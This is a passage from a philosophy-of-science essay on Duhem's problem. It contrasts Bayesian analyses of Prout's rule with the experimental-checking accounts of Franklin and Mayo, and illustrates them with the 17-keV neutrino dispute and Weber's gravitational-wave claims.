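The last row is a rough guess at what a chemist would have believed once Stas and Marignac had agreed on 35.46. By then few chemists shared Thomson's confidence in the rule. The row also favours Prout's rule too much, because 35.46 is about as far from a whole number as possible, and measurement error no longer makes such a reading especially likely if the rule is true. If the probability of that reading given the rule were 0.01 instead of 0.02, the probability of the rule would fall to about 0.01.

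*The Duhem Problem* objects that a probability of 0.9 was too high even for the early period, because chemists on the Continent were always sceptical. Howson and Urbach could answer that they were describing Thomson, not Berzelius. With a different pair of probabilities, Berzelius would also count as rational, although he and Thomson drew opposite conclusions from much the same experiments.

### Whether the calculation blamed the right assumption

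Howson and Urbach's chemist ends up almost sure that the measurements are at fault. The figure of 35.83 was in fact wrong, since chlorine's atomic weight is about 35.45. But the correct value is even further from 36, so measurement error does not explain why chlorine's weight is not a whole number. Its weight is fractional because chlorine has two kinds of atom, a possibility nobody was considering in 1815.

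A rational conclusion can be false, so this does not refute the analysis. A Bayesian could also say that A was defined too narrowly. If A includes every assumption needed to infer the weight of an atom from a laboratory weighing, including the assumption that a pure element has only one kind of atom, then A was false and the calculation correctly placed the error there. But the chemist would learn only that at least one of these assumptions was wrong, not which one, and Duhem had already made that point.

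It is more useful to divide A into the claim that the measurements are accurate and the claim that chlorine has a single kind of atom. Suppose a supporter of Prout's rule gives the rule a probability of 0.9, the first claim 0.6 and the second 0.99. For simplicity, suppose also that E is equally probable under every combination it does not rule out. The probability that all three claims are true is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.535. E rules out that combination, so the supporter divides the probability of each remaining combination by their total, 0.465. His probability for faulty measurements rises from 0.4 to 0.86, while his probability for more than one kind of chlorine atom rises only from 0.01 to about 0.02.

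Now suppose that he holds the same views in 1860, except that Stas has raised his confidence in the measurements to 0.999. The eliminated combination had a probability of 0.89, so he divides the remaining probabilities by 0.11. The probability of more than one kind of atom rises from 0.01 to 0.09, while the probability of faulty measurements is still below 0.01. The probability of Prout's rule drops to 0.09. Anybody who still wanted to defend the rule would have a reason to ask whether chlorine had more than one kind of atom, because this had become ten times as likely as an error by Stas.

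So the analysis can direct attention to the faulty assumption if someone has already considered it as a possible source of error and independent work has shown that the others are not at fault. It could not have helped a chemist who had never thought of the assumption, because he had no probability to revise. He could at most have reserved some probability for errors he had not thought of.

### Strevens: the effect of the refutation alone

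The anomaly affects T in two ways in these calculations. It shows that T and A are not both true, and it may also be more probable under some of the remaining combinations than under others. Michael Strevens tried to separate these effects in *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001). He argued that the standard solution begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution. Such a person could refuse to say how probable 35.83 is if Prout's rule is true and the measurements are bad, since without A the rule predicts no reading.

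Strevens's formula does not need that number. Write P(A|T) for the probability of A if T is true, and Q(T) for the probability of T after someone learns only that T and A are not both true. Then

Q(T) = P(T) × (1 − P(A|T)) / (1 − P(A|T) × P(T))

The numerator is the probability that T is true and A is false. The denominator is the probability that they are not both true. With prior probabilities of 0.9 for T and 0.6 for A, the result is 0.36 / 0.46 = 0.783. The same calculation lowers the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.06 / 0.46 = 0.13.

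Howson and Urbach's figure for T was 0.878. The refutation alone lowers the odds on Prout's rule from 9 to 3.6. The odds then double to 7.2 because E is twice as probable if the rule is true and the measurements are bad as it is if the rule is false. This doubling accounts for the whole gap, and it depends on setting the first of those probabilities at 0.02, a value that a sceptic might refuse to supply.

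Dorling used the same starting probabilities for Newton's theory, so the refutation alone would lower its probability to 0.783 as well. Its probability ended at 0.897 because most of its rivals could not explain the Moon's acceleration either. If two theories are equally probable and rest on equally probable assumptions, a refutation alone lowers their probabilities equally, and the theory whose rivals explain the result worse ends up more probable.

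By Strevens's formula, T always loses probability unless its supporters were already certain that A was false, and it loses more the more confident they were of A. A chemist who gave A a probability of 0.6 had already allowed a 0.4 chance that something was wrong with the measurements, so he could blame them without losing much confidence in T. A chemist who gave A 0.95 had allowed only a 0.05 chance, so his confidence in T would fall further. This is one way to describe what is wrong with many ad hoc rescues, in which a scientist relies heavily on a possibility he would have dismissed before the anomaly. Strevens thought his approach could lead to a satisfactory account of such rescues.

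The formula also does not assume that T and A are independent, because it uses the probability of A given T. Independence is doubtful in Prout's case, where chlorine was not the only anomalous element. In Howson and Urbach's example, boron weighed 0.829 on the scale O = 1, where the rule required 0.875. Suppose A says that chemical measurements in general are accurate enough. After chlorine, T and A cannot both be true, so a chemist who believes the rule must believe that the measurements are inaccurate. Boron's weight then no longer counts against the rule, and with Howson and Urbach's likelihoods it raises the rule's probability from 0.88 to about 0.94. Every further anomaly would raise it again.

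That would give Prout's supporters a permanent excuse. Howson and Urbach can avoid this by making A a claim about one measurement, with a separate assumption for each element. If each assumption has a prior probability of 0.6 and is independent of the others, each anomaly multiplies the odds on the rule by 0.8, and ten anomalies bring its probability down to just under one half. In reality the assumptions were partly dependent, because chemists used some of the same methods and reagents for different elements.

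Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied to Strevens in 2005, arguing that his analysis depends on an idealisation far stronger than it looks. Q(T) is the right final probability for T only if E is exactly as probable when T is true and A is false as it is when T is false. Neither of the famous examples meets this condition, since the two probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01 for Prout, and 0.05 and about 0.02 for the Moon. Strevens answered the same year that they had misread his central claim, and that he had meant the formula to measure only the part of the effect that comes from refuting T and A together.

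On that reading his formula is correct but not sufficient. A scientist deciding whether to keep Newton's theory should also consider that its rivals do no better, which Q(T) leaves out. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a later comparison of the two models, also favors Dorling's. Strevens's formula is still a useful check on a calculation like Howson and Urbach's, because it shows how much of the result comes from the likelihoods.

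### Whose probabilities?

Both approaches begin with a probability for T and a probability for A. Mayo points out that anyone can do Dorling's calculation in reverse. If a scientist holds the beliefs Dorling described, but with T and A exchanged, then A keeps a probability of 0.897 and T's falls to 0.003. Howson and Urbach described Duhem's problem as finding out which theory "should be regarded as the false element", but Mayo thinks they showed only which theory someone with certain beliefs will regard as false. Worrall made similar criticisms in 1993. John Earman (1992), a philosopher of physics, called the Bayesian treatment a "highly qualified success". He thought it represented the problem in an illuminating way but, as Mayo reads him, did not solve it.

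Howson and Urbach compared their method to deductive logic. The steps of a valid argument are not subjective just because somebody merely believes its premises. In the same way, a chemist's starting probabilities may be his own opinion, but what follows from them is not. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it does not help much with Duhem's problem, because Stas and Marignac disagreed about which premise to give up, not about how to reason from premises.

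A second reply is that the numbers were not chosen to get the desired answer. Dorling said that a historian should use his best guesses about what scientists believed, without first checking whether they make the scientists look rational, and then see whether slightly different guesses change the result. This is good practice but hard to follow, because the probability for T is supposed to be what the chemist believed before he took E into account. Prout already had the chlorine figure when he framed his rule, and he adjusted it in the same paper. A historian therefore has to imagine how confident Prout would have been if he had not known the chlorine figure, and Mayo doubts that anyone can do this reliably.

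There may be no exact probability to find. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, says that nobody doubts people expect some things more strongly than others, but it is reasonable to doubt that a scientist has a precise degree of belief in every theory that matters to his work. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey suggested that the bets a person would accept reveal such degrees of belief, but no one offered Prout bets of this kind.

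Some Bayesians have tried to restrict the starting probabilities. Abner Shimony advised scientists to give any theory under serious consideration a fairly low probability, to leave plenty for theories nobody has thought of. Mayo observes that Dorling's 0.9 for Newton leaves such theories only 0.1. Howson and Urbach's 0.9 for Prout does the same. The third chemist in the table above follows Shimony's advice. He ends with 0.26 for the rule and 0.45 for the measurements, so he has no strong opinion about either. That seems sensible for a chemist in 1815, but it does not explain why Thomson was so confident.

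### Howson's defence of starting probabilities

Howson argued that scientists cannot do without starting probabilities. He wrote that after a test everyone really wants to know how probable the hypothesis now is, and no one can work that out without saying how probable it was before. He also held that "personal opinions are ineradicable". In *Response to Howson and Laudan*, Mayo (1997) replied that she does not want to know how strongly someone believes something. If Howson told her his degree of belief, she would ask whether it was warranted.

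Howson and Mayo argued over an example that Howson had designed, in which 99.9 per cent of a population has a certain disease. Mayo changed it to a population in which 99.9 per cent of students are not ready for college. Ready students always pass the admissions test, and unready ones pass 5 per cent of the time. The question is whether Mary, who comes from this population and passes the test, is ready.

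Out of 100,000 such students, 100 are ready and all of them pass. Of the 99,900 who are not ready, 4,995 pass. So 98 per cent of those who pass are unready, and Howson concluded that Mary probably is too. Mayo objected that Mary could not have done better on the test. If she had come from a population where half the students are ready, the chance that she was unready, given the same score, would have been less than 5 per cent. Mayo thought a test of Mary's ability should not depend on which population she comes from.

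Howson is right about how to bet on a student when nothing else is known about them. Mayo is also right that the score is good evidence of readiness, since it multiplies the odds of readiness by 20 in either population. A Bayesian can accept both. But the example makes starting probabilities look more secure than they are in Prout's case. An admissions officer can find the proportion of students who are ready by counting them, but there is no population of theories from which Prout drew his, so its starting probability can't be found this way.

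Mayo has a further objection, which Howson's side can answer better. She distinguishes having positive grounds to think A is false from merely lacking good grounds to think it is true. In 1815 chemists had reason to be unsure of their measurements, but the chlorine anomaly did not by itself show that anything was wrong with them. Yet Howson and Urbach's chemist becomes 93 per cent sure that the measurements were inadequate.

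Thomson has to doubt the measurements if he is going to stay so confident in Prout. Once he accepts that T and A are not both true, the probabilities he gives them cannot add up to more than 1. If he keeps T at 0.88, he can give A at most 0.12. He cannot consistently say that the rule is almost certainly true and keep an open mind about the measurements. To keep an open mind about them, as Mayo recommends, a chemist has to lower his confidence in the rule to about one half. Working with probabilities lets Thomson see what his confidence in Prout commits him to, which he might miss if he relied on good sense.

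### Does agreement with history support the method?

Howson and Urbach also took the match between their calculation and what Prout and Thomson did as a sign that "the Bayesian model is essentially correct". Mayo replies that reconstructing an episode in Bayesian terms does nothing to show that the model is correct, since she can reconstruct it just as easily in other terms.

Howson and Urbach's treatment of psychology also weakens their claim. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had concluded from experiments that people are not Bayesians at all. *The Duhem Problem* reports that Howson and Urbach replied that people make mistakes, and drew a parallel with logic. People are shown four cards, marked E, K, 4 and 7, and asked which ones to turn over to test whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4, or just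 E, and nobody thinks that this refutes logic. The parallel is good if Bayes's theorem is a standard for how people ought to reason. But if Kahneman and Tversky's subjects do not count against that standard, it is hard to see why Thomson should count in its favour.

Gershman (2019) uses the Bayesian treatments by Dorling, Howson and Urbach, and Strevens to explain people's resistance to contrary evidence, which psychologists generally treat as a flaw in reasoning. Gershman also notes that new auxiliary assumptions can lead to discoveries, as they did with Neptune. The Bayesian explanation makes it risky to call people irrational just because they blame an auxiliary assumption. It also means that people can follow Bayes's theorem exactly and hardly change their minds if, for example, they are sure enough of a conspiracy and doubtful enough of everyone who reports on it.

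Hartmann considers contemporary Bayesianism a progressive research programme, though less so in the history of science. Prout's case supports his reservation, because the calculation is more useful for working out what a set of beliefs implies than for explaining why chemists held them.

### How the same evidence can drive chemists apart

The chlorine anomaly drives chemists with different starting probabilities further apart, although Bayesians often say that such differences soon cease to matter because accumulating evidence brings people towards agreement. A chemist who starts with 0.9 for Prout's rule and 0.6 for the measurements gives the rule odds 36 times as high as a chemist who starts with 0.2 and 0.95. After both learn of the anomaly, the first chemist's odds are 288 times as high as the second's.

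The two chemists' views diverge because they disagree about A. The first thinks that, if Prout's rule is true, there is a 40 per cent chance that the measurements are bad enough to produce an anomaly, while the second puts that chance at 5 per cent. The same result is therefore much stronger evidence against the rule for the second chemist than for the first. More results of the same kind may not bring their views closer, especially if the first chemist attributes each one to the same general inaccuracy.

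Evidence about A, the reliability of the measurements, can bring the first chemist to the same conclusion as the chemist of the 1860s. Suppose he keeps his 0.9 for Prout's rule but, before he considers the anomaly, learns enough about the measurements to raise his confidence in them. If he gives them 0.95, the anomaly lowers his probability for the rule to 0.47. At 0.99 it falls to 0.15, and at 0.999 to 0.02, which is where the chemist of the 1860s ended up. He can get there without sharing the other chemist's initial opinion of Prout's rule, as long as he accepts results like Turner's on silver chloride.

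## Franklin and Mayo: test the measurement independently of the theory

Turner could test whether silver chloride loses chlorine as it dries without taking a position on Prout's rule, and chemists on both sides could accept his result. Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of physics at the University of Colorado, and Deborah Mayo both rely on checks of this kind. They argue that scientists can often establish whether a result is real without first deciding how much to believe the theory it threatens. Dorling divided the blame between T and A by calculation, whereas Franklin and Mayo would rather test A experimentally.

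### Franklin's strategies

Franklin has collected arguments physicists use to defend their results. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, he and Slobodan Perović stress that the list is incomplete and that nothing on it guarantees a correct result. Physicists use whichever strategies suit the experiment.

The simplest test is calibration, which means checking an instrument on a case where the answer is already known. A physicist with a new kind of spectrometer can point it at glowing hydrogen and see whether it records the Balmer series, a set of wavelengths known since the nineteenth century. If it doesn't, the physicist has reason to doubt its other readings. Experimenters can also look for a distortion they expect. In the 1940s, chemists measuring the infrared spectra of organic substances sometimes had to mix the sample into an oil paste. They expected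 the oil's spectrum to appear on top of the sample's, and finding it there gave them more confidence in the rest of the reading.

Another of Franklin's strategies, which he named after Sherlock Holmes, is to eliminate every other explanation of a result and accept the one that remains. For example, scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings argued that neither lightning, dust, the planet's surroundings nor faults in the radio link could have caused the signals.

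Sometimes the pattern of the results is itself evidence that they don't come from a fault in the instrument. Galileo's telescope was crude enough to produce stray spots of light near Jupiter. But it is very hard to think of a fault that would make spots circle the planet, pass into eclipse and obey Kepler's third law, by which the cube of a moon's distance is proportional to the square of its period. Robert Millikan made a similar argument about the charge on his oil drops. He had watched it change between 1,000 and 2,000 times, and each change was a small whole multiple of the same amount.

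Statistical arguments address whether a result is due to chance. In the 1960s, particle physicists searched for new particles by looking for bumps on graphs, and usually accepted a bump that stood three standard deviations above the background. Chance alone produces a bump that large in 0.27 per cent of intervals, so a thousand intervals should contain two or three false bumps. After someone pointed out how many graphs physicists were plotting each year, they raised the requirement to four standard deviations, which chance produces in about one in sixteen thousand intervals.

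Two more strategies come from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who asked why biologists believe what they see through a microscope. One reason is that they can stain a cell or inject fluid into it, predict how the image should change, and check whether it does. The other is that they see the same pattern of dense bodies in cells with ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes, which work on different physical principles. Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if they all produced the same false pattern.

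Franklin has since added blind analysis, in which physicists decide which data to keep before they know what result those data will give. Boyd discusses a case in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021) where the order of events matters for the same reason. Astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse to test Einstein's theory left out one telescope's plates, which disagreed with the theory. But they had noted before measuring the plates that the telescope was out of focus, so their reason for distrusting the plates did not depend on the result.

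### Where theory comes back in

Two of Franklin's strategies rely openly on theory. In one, physicists trust an instrument because they have good evidence for the theory of how it works, as they do for the electron microscope and the radio telescope. Relying on theory in this way is usually harmless, since the physics of electron beams does not depend on what cells contain. But theory can affect which events an instrument can record. Physicists designed one detector to study neutrino collisions that produce a muon, a heavy relative of the electron, and it recorded only those. Theorists then became interested in weak neutral currents, which produce no muon. The detector could have passed every calibration test and still missed all such events, so the physicists had to change it.

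The other strategy is to accept a result because it agrees with a well-supported theory of the thing observed. Two experiments that found the W particle measured its mass at 81 and 80 GeV, and theory had predicted 82. Franklin argued that a background effect was very unlikely to imitate the particle so closely. This is a good argument, but it works only for results that fit a theory physicists already trust. An anomaly for T disagrees with T by definition, so a physicist who insisted on such agreement would never accept evidence against T.

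Theory can also affect how long people keep looking for mistakes. Einstein and de Haas stopped searching for errors in their magnetism experiment when their answer, which was wrong, matched their model. The model therefore biased their decision to stop, even if each check they made was neutral.

It is harder to say whether theory influenced the result in Morpurgo's search for free quarks, particles that would carry a third or two thirds of an electron's charge. His apparatus at first gave charges of every size. He moved its plates further apart, began to get only whole charges, and concluded that it now worked. The sociologist Andrew Pickering says that Morpurgo adjusted the apparatus until it agreed with a theory he was willing to accept. Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the apparatus had failed a calibration test, because experiments since Millikan's had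 found that charge comes in whole units. Franklin is right that Morpurgo had good reason to distrust a continuous range of charges, which neither the theory with free quarks nor the theory without them predicted. But to justify stopping his adjustments when whole charges appeared, Morpurgo also needed some reason to think that the new arrangement would have revealed a fractional charge.

### The 17-keV neutrino

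Physicists dealt with this question in a dispute that began in 1985. In beta decay, a nucleus emits an electron and a neutrino, which share a fixed amount of energy. If the neutrino has almost no mass, the electron can carry away nearly all of it. If about one neutrino in a hundred were instead heavy, with a mass equivalent to 17 keV, or about a thirtieth of the electron's, the electrons emitted with heavy neutrinos would always fall at least 17 keV short of the maximum. A graph of electron energies would have a slight kink 17 keV below its upper end, whichever kind of nucleus was decaying.

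John Simpson of the University of Guelph implanted tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in a silicon detector and found such a distortion. Tritium's decay electrons have at most 18.6 keV of energy, and the distortion appeared at 1.5 keV. As *Neutrino Mistakes* (2019) explains, the difference implies a neutrino of about 17.1 keV, which Simpson thought was emitted in 3 per cent of decays. The core theory, T, was that beta decay produces no such particle. The main auxiliary assumption, A, was that Simpson's detector and analysis had not distorted the spectrum.

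Others soon looked for the kink with sulphur-35, whose electrons reach 167 keV. In *Experimental Search for a Heavy Neutrino in the Beta Spectrum of S35* (1985), Altzitzoglou, Calaprice and colleagues at Princeton found no kink and put the share of heavy neutrinos at 0.4 per cent or less. Six experiments had given negative results by 1989, according to Europhysics News (1991). Several positive results followed, from Guelph, Oxford, Berkeley and Zagreb. The strongest came from Oxford, where Hime and Jelley's *New Evidence for the 17 keV Neutrino* (1991) reported a distortion of eight standard deviations in the sulphur spectrum and a heavy share of 0.84 per cent.

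All the positive results came from solid-state detectors, in which the electron gives up its energy inside a crystal. Nobody had found the kink with a magnetic spectrometer, which sorts electrons by how far a magnetic field bends their paths. Sceptics suspected that the crystals were producing the kink. Simpson replied that the spectrometer groups were smoothing it away, because they had to adjust the overall shape of their curves before fitting them. His worry was reasonable, since *Constraints on the Active and Sterile Neutrino Masses from Beta-Ray Spectra* (2015) describes one experiment in which the adjustment was 4.5 per cent, several times the size of the effect.

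Researchers answered these complaints by improving the experiments. Hirokane Kawakami's group at the University of Tokyo recorded enough electrons to look for a kink in narrow bands of energy without fitting the whole curve. A Caltech group covered part of its source with foil to create an artificial kink, and reported in *New limits on the 17 keV neutrino* (1992) that its spectrometer was sensitive to such features. Stuart Freedman's Argonne and Berkeley team used the same type of source and detector as Oxford, but guided the electrons to the detector with a magnetic field instead of blocking stray ones with metal baffles, as Oxford had.

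| Experiment | Source | Instrument | Share of heavy neutrinos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson, 1985 | Tritium | Solid-state detector | 3% |
| Oxford, 1991 | Sulphur-35 | Solid-state detector | 0.84% |
| Tokyo, 1992 | Nickel-63 | Magnetic spectrometer | Below 0.1% |
| Caltech, 1992 | Sulphur-35 | Magnetic spectrometer | Below 0.2% |
| Argonne, 1993 | Sulphur-35 | Solid-state detector | −0.04% ± 0.11% |

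(The Argonne uncertainty combines the statistical and systematic errors. A negative share is impossible, but random error can produce one when the true share is close to zero.)

The Argonne team also tested whether they would have detected a heavy neutrino. They mixed a little carbon-14 into the sulphur. Its electrons reach only 156.5 keV, so it adds a small second curve with a lower maximum energy, much as a heavy neutrino would. Fitting the mixture as pure sulphur gave a reduced chi-squared of 3.5, where a value near 1 means a good fit. Allowing for carbon lowered it to 1.06. The fit put carbon's share of the decays at 1.4 per cent, close to the 1.34 per cent the team had measured while preparing the source. They then found no kink in pure sulphur. *Evidence against a 17 keV neutrino* (1993) therefore reports a negative result and shows that the apparatus could have given a positive one.

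We can express the value of that demonstration as a change in the miss rate, m, which is the probability that a method finds nothing although the thing sought is there. The false alarm rate, f, is the probability that it reports a find although the thing is absent. When an experiment finds nothing, Bayes's theorem multiplies the odds on the heavy neutrino by

m / (1 − f)

Suppose f is 0.05. A physicist who thinks the apparatus has an even chance of missing the kink should roughly halve her odds that the heavy neutrino exists. If the carbon test persuades her that m is only 0.01, she should instead divide them by 95. She can revise m whether or not she believes in heavy neutrinos, because everyone agreed that the carbon was there.

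### How believers found the faults

Andrew Hime, a former student of Simpson's, told Physics Today that the Argonne result came as a shock (*In Old and New Experiments, the 17-keV Neutrino Goes Away*, 1993). Leo Piilonen and Alexander Abashian had already used a computer simulation to argue that electrons bouncing off the Oxford baffles could imitate the neutrino. Hime had paid little attention because he knew that many more electrons scattered at the detector than off the baffles, and he had shown that the scattering at the detector did not affect the signal. He had also seen the signal at Guelph in experiments without baffles.

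After the Argonne experiment, Hime did his own simulation and checked it with sources that emit electrons of a single energy. Electrons that scattered at the detector lost widely varying amounts of energy, which was harmless. About 1 per cent scattered off the baffles, but nearly all of those lost less than 20 keV, so they distorted the part of the curve that mattered. Once Hime allowed for them, the Oxford data fitted equally well without a heavy neutrino.

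At Berkeley, Eric Norman's group had grown carbon-14 into a germanium detector and found the neutrino signal in four separate runs. A guard ring round the crystal was supposed to reject electrons that might escape from the edge. When the group got equipment to examine the rejected events, they found that the ring was rejecting far too many because of electrical interference between it and the crystal. The signal disappeared when they stopped using the ring.

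Hime and Norman had both published evidence for the particle, so it is hard to argue that they found these faults because they were committed to the standard theory. Not all theorists were hostile to the particle either. Sheldon Glashow published a paper on how to fit it into physics, although he apparently bet Simpson a bottle of wine that it did not exist.

Physicists had not explained all the evidence for the 17-keV neutrino. An independent reanalysis, *On the strength of the evidence for the 17 keV neutrino* (1992), found that a distortion remained in the Oxford data after corrections, though it no longer fitted a 17-keV neutrino. Later work on sulphur-35 attributed the distortion mostly to energy that electrons lost inside the source. In 1993 nobody had yet explained Simpson's own results from Guelph. Franklin holds, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in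 Physics*, that scientists can reasonably distrust a result without knowing exactly what went wrong, if enough other results disagree with it. That seems right here, because tests had shown that the conflicting experiments could detect the effect.

### When different methods share a fault

Simpson thought it very peculiar that so many different arrangements had given the same false signal, a coincidence Hacking would have called preposterous. But the results agreed less closely than they seemed to. Simpson first put the heavy neutrino's share at 3 per cent and the Oxford group put it at 0.84 per cent, though a real particle should appear in the same proportion everywhere. The later groups also knew where to look, so a distortion near 17 keV would have interested them, but they might have looked for a fault if it had appeared at another energy. Norman's four runs did little to rule out a shared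 error, because they all used the same guard ring.

The philosopher Sylvia Culp argued in the 1990s that agreement between techniques is strong evidence only if they do not depend on the same assumptions. Each technique may rely on some theory to turn raw data into a result. If those theories differ, a mistake in one should not make all the techniques agree. One of her cases was the mesosome, a pouch that biologists saw for years in electron micrographs of bacteria. They had usually treated the cells with chemical fixatives first. When they froze the cells quickly instead, mesosomes mostly disappeared, and biologists now generally regard them as a product of the preparation, which more micrographs of chemically fixed cells would not have revealed.

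An invented example shows how much a shared assumption matters. Suppose each of several methods has a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, two methods will both raise a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, and three will do so 0.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose that half of each method's false alarms come from an assumption they all share. Two methods will then be wrong together about 5.3 per cent of the time, and three about 5.0 per cent. Adding more methods that share the assumption cannot reduce the rate below 5 per cent.

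Turner's and Stas's different routes to chlorine's weight had this weakness, since all of them weighed enormous numbers of atoms together.

### Weber's detectors and the experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that checks like these can settle a serious dispute on their own. To find out whether gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, physicists need a good detector. But a good detector is one that gives the right result, and they don't know what the right result is until they know whether the waves are there. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018), he explains that repeating the experiment does not break the circle. Experiments take skill that nobody can fully write down, so when a repetition fails, people can always argue that the experimenters did it badly.

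His main example is Joseph Weber, who built the first gravitational-wave detectors. Weber hung large aluminium bars, which a passing wave should make vibrate very slightly. Heat and other disturbances also make a bar vibrate, so he used two bars far apart and counted how often both signals jumped above a chosen threshold at the same time. Around 1970, he reported more of these coincidences than chance would produce. According to Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, the rate was about a thousand times what general relativity led physicists to expect. Six other groups looked for the waves and found none.

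Franklin thinks physicists had good reasons to believe the six groups, and none of the main ones depends on general relativity. The critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. When Weber said their method was less sensitive than his, they tried his on their own data and still found nothing. They also sent sound pulses of known strength into their bars and detected them with their own method. Neither they nor Weber could detect such pulses with his method. A programming error had also created false coincidences in Weber's results, and he had once reported coincidences between two sets of data recorded four hours apart.

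Richard Garwin, one of the critics, also argued in Physics Today in 1974 that gravitational waves could not have caused Weber's coincidences. A bar of Weber's type reacts slowly, so a real disturbance should produce coincidences spread over several tenths of a second, but Weber's were all in a single tenth. Garwin's colleague James Levine had simulated the apparatus to check the expected spread. Garwin and Levine also showed by simulation that choosing the threshold that gives the largest effect can create a signal from noise. Weber denied choosing his threshold this way, and in 1976 he published data in which the excess appeared at every threshold he tried. Other physicists mostly ignored this paper.

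Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, replied that the sound pulses need not have settled the matter, because they stood in for gravitational waves and Weber could have refused to accept that a bar reacts to both in the same way. The same objection would be silly for a voltmeter, because one can calibrate it with a known voltage, but in the 1970s nobody could produce a gravitational wave of known strength.

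Weber did try something like this, suggesting that his bars might contain stored energy that a weak wave could release, which would make them more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Ronald Drever's group tested the idea by sending pulses too weak to detect into their bar for two months, and none became detectable. They also sent trains of five stronger pulses. If the first pulse had released stored energy, less should have remained for the last, but all five were about the same height. Weber then proposed that the real waves came in longer pulses than his critics expected, but Drever had looked for those as well.

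So Collins is right that a determined defender can always question the calibration, which is Duhem's point applied to instruments. But each time Weber questioned it, he had to say how a gravitational wave differed from the pulse, and others could usually test his answer. After several of his answers failed, he still had ways to defend his result but no good evidence for any of them.

Franklin also notes that the case is unusual, since in most experiments nobody doubts that the calibration signal is a fair substitute. Collins himself described a laser whose builders could tell that it worked because it vaporised concrete. The regress is therefore most serious when scientists are looking for something new with an instrument they cannot test on a known example.

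Franklin and Collins have narrowed their disagreement. Collins denies that he called Weber's critics irrational. He argued in *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981) that their results were ambiguous, since a failure to find gravitational waves could mean that they lacked skill, and that the dispute ended because Garwin stated flatly that Weber was wrong and others followed. In a joint chapter, Franklin and Collins (2016) agree that social factors play some part in the acceptance of results. They still disagree about whether to rely mainly on published papers, as Franklin does, or on interviews, and about what some of the physicists intended. Collins also still holds, in a passage that Boyd quotes, that Franklin's criteria are necessary but not sufficient "where dispute runs deep".

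Later gravitational-wave teams used a more demanding kind of calibration. A few people secretly added false signals to the data, and the rest had to find and analyse them without knowing whether they were real. This tested the analysts' judgment as well as the instrument. When the detectors recorded a wave in September 2015, Collins decided in less than a week that it was real. As a sociologist, however, he will not use its reality to explain why physicists believe in it.

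### Which checks are enough?

Franklin regards none of his strategies as necessary, but Boyd thinks some are. In her view, physicists cannot make a credible case unless they have calibrated their instruments, understood how the instruments work, and dealt with plausible sources of error. She considers blind analysis and independent confirmation desirable, and intervention and reproducing known distortions optional. This ranking is reasonable, since astronomers cannot intervene in a star and some experiments are too expensive to repeat by another method.

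Wendy Parker goes further in *Franklin, Holmes, and the Epistemology of Computer Simulation* (2008). She argues that a slightly expanded version of the Sherlock Holmes strategy is enough to justify believing a result, whereas a scientist could apply several of the other strategies successfully and still not be justified. A calibration test, for instance, helps only if the instrument's performance on the known case is a good guide to its performance on the new one. It helps very little if someone has adjusted the instrument specifically to pass. On her account, calibration and the other checks are mainly useful for ruling out particular errors.

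The Oxford experiment supports Parker on this. A result of eight standard deviations ruled out chance, and earlier experiments at Guelph seemed to confirm it, but Hime had not ruled out the baffles as a source of error. However, a scientist can eliminate only the errors she has thought of. Hime had considered scattering but dismissed the part of it that mattered. Stas was in a similar position with chlorine's two kinds of atom. Parker's strategy is sufficient if the list of possible errors is complete enough, which scientists have to judge from experience with similar instruments.

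### Mayo's severe tests

Mayo uses the idea of a severe test to assess how well an experiment has ruled out a particular error. A test is severe if it would very probably have exposed the error had it been present. A hypothesis passes such a test when the results agree with it and would very probably have agreed with it less well if it were false. The probability here is how often the test would expose the error, not how strongly anyone believes the hypothesis.

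In the Argonne result, for example, the measured share of heavy neutrinos was −0.04 per cent, with a combined uncertainty of 0.11 percentage points. Here we assume that the errors are normally distributed.

- If the true share were 0.84 per cent, as the Oxford group had reported, a result this low would be almost eight standard errors below what the team should expect. It would practically never happen.
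- If the true share were 0.2 per cent, the team would get a result this low about 2 per cent of the time.
- If it were 0.05 per cent, they would do so about 21 per cent of the time.

The claim that the share is below 0.84 per cent has therefore passed an extremely severe test. The claim that it is below 0.2 per cent has passed a severe one, but the evidence that it is below 0.05 per cent is weak. These figures are reliable only if the stated uncertainty is correct, which is why the team's test with carbon was so important.

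Franklin and Mayo would recommend much the same experiments for different reasons. Franklin, working with Howson, justified many of his strategies by Bayes's theorem. Parker suggests that Mayo would value them only because they can help scientists carry out severe tests for specific errors. Mayo's version avoids the starting probabilities that she had criticised in Dorling's calculation, but it still requires the probability of the result if the hypothesis is false. That probability is hard to find when "false" covers every possible rival to Newton's theory, so Mayo proposes testing smaller claims. In *Philosophy of Scientific Experiment* (2023), she writes that "Experiment is always local" and asks which alternatives a scientist has to rule out for one inference.

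This leads to a different treatment of Duhem's problem. A scientist can blame A only if a test has found a fault in it, as Hime's work on the baffles did, and can blame T only if A has passed severe tests. If neither condition is met, she should say that the evidence does not yet show where the fault lies. That would have been the right verdict on the heavy neutrino in 1991, because the spectrometer groups had not yet answered Simpson's complaint about their adjustments and nobody had shown that the Oxford detector was free of distortion.

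The same verdict applies to chlorine in 1815, and even in 1860, when Stas had severely tested its atomic weight but nobody could test whether it had only one kind of atom. A chemist who saw that the second question was still open could have accepted Stas's measurement and left Prout's rule undecided. Marignac's list of untested possibilities was a reason to wait, but a chemist who overlooked that question would probably have agreed with Stas that the rule was false.

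A scientist who follows Mayo may have to wait a long time, because some assumption always remains untested. Mayo's standard gives little guidance to scientists who must choose a theory in the meantime, as physicists had to when several beta-decay experiments conflicted with the V-A theory of the weak force.

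## Where the accounts disagree, tested on conflicts in physics

### May confidence in a theory count against a measurement?

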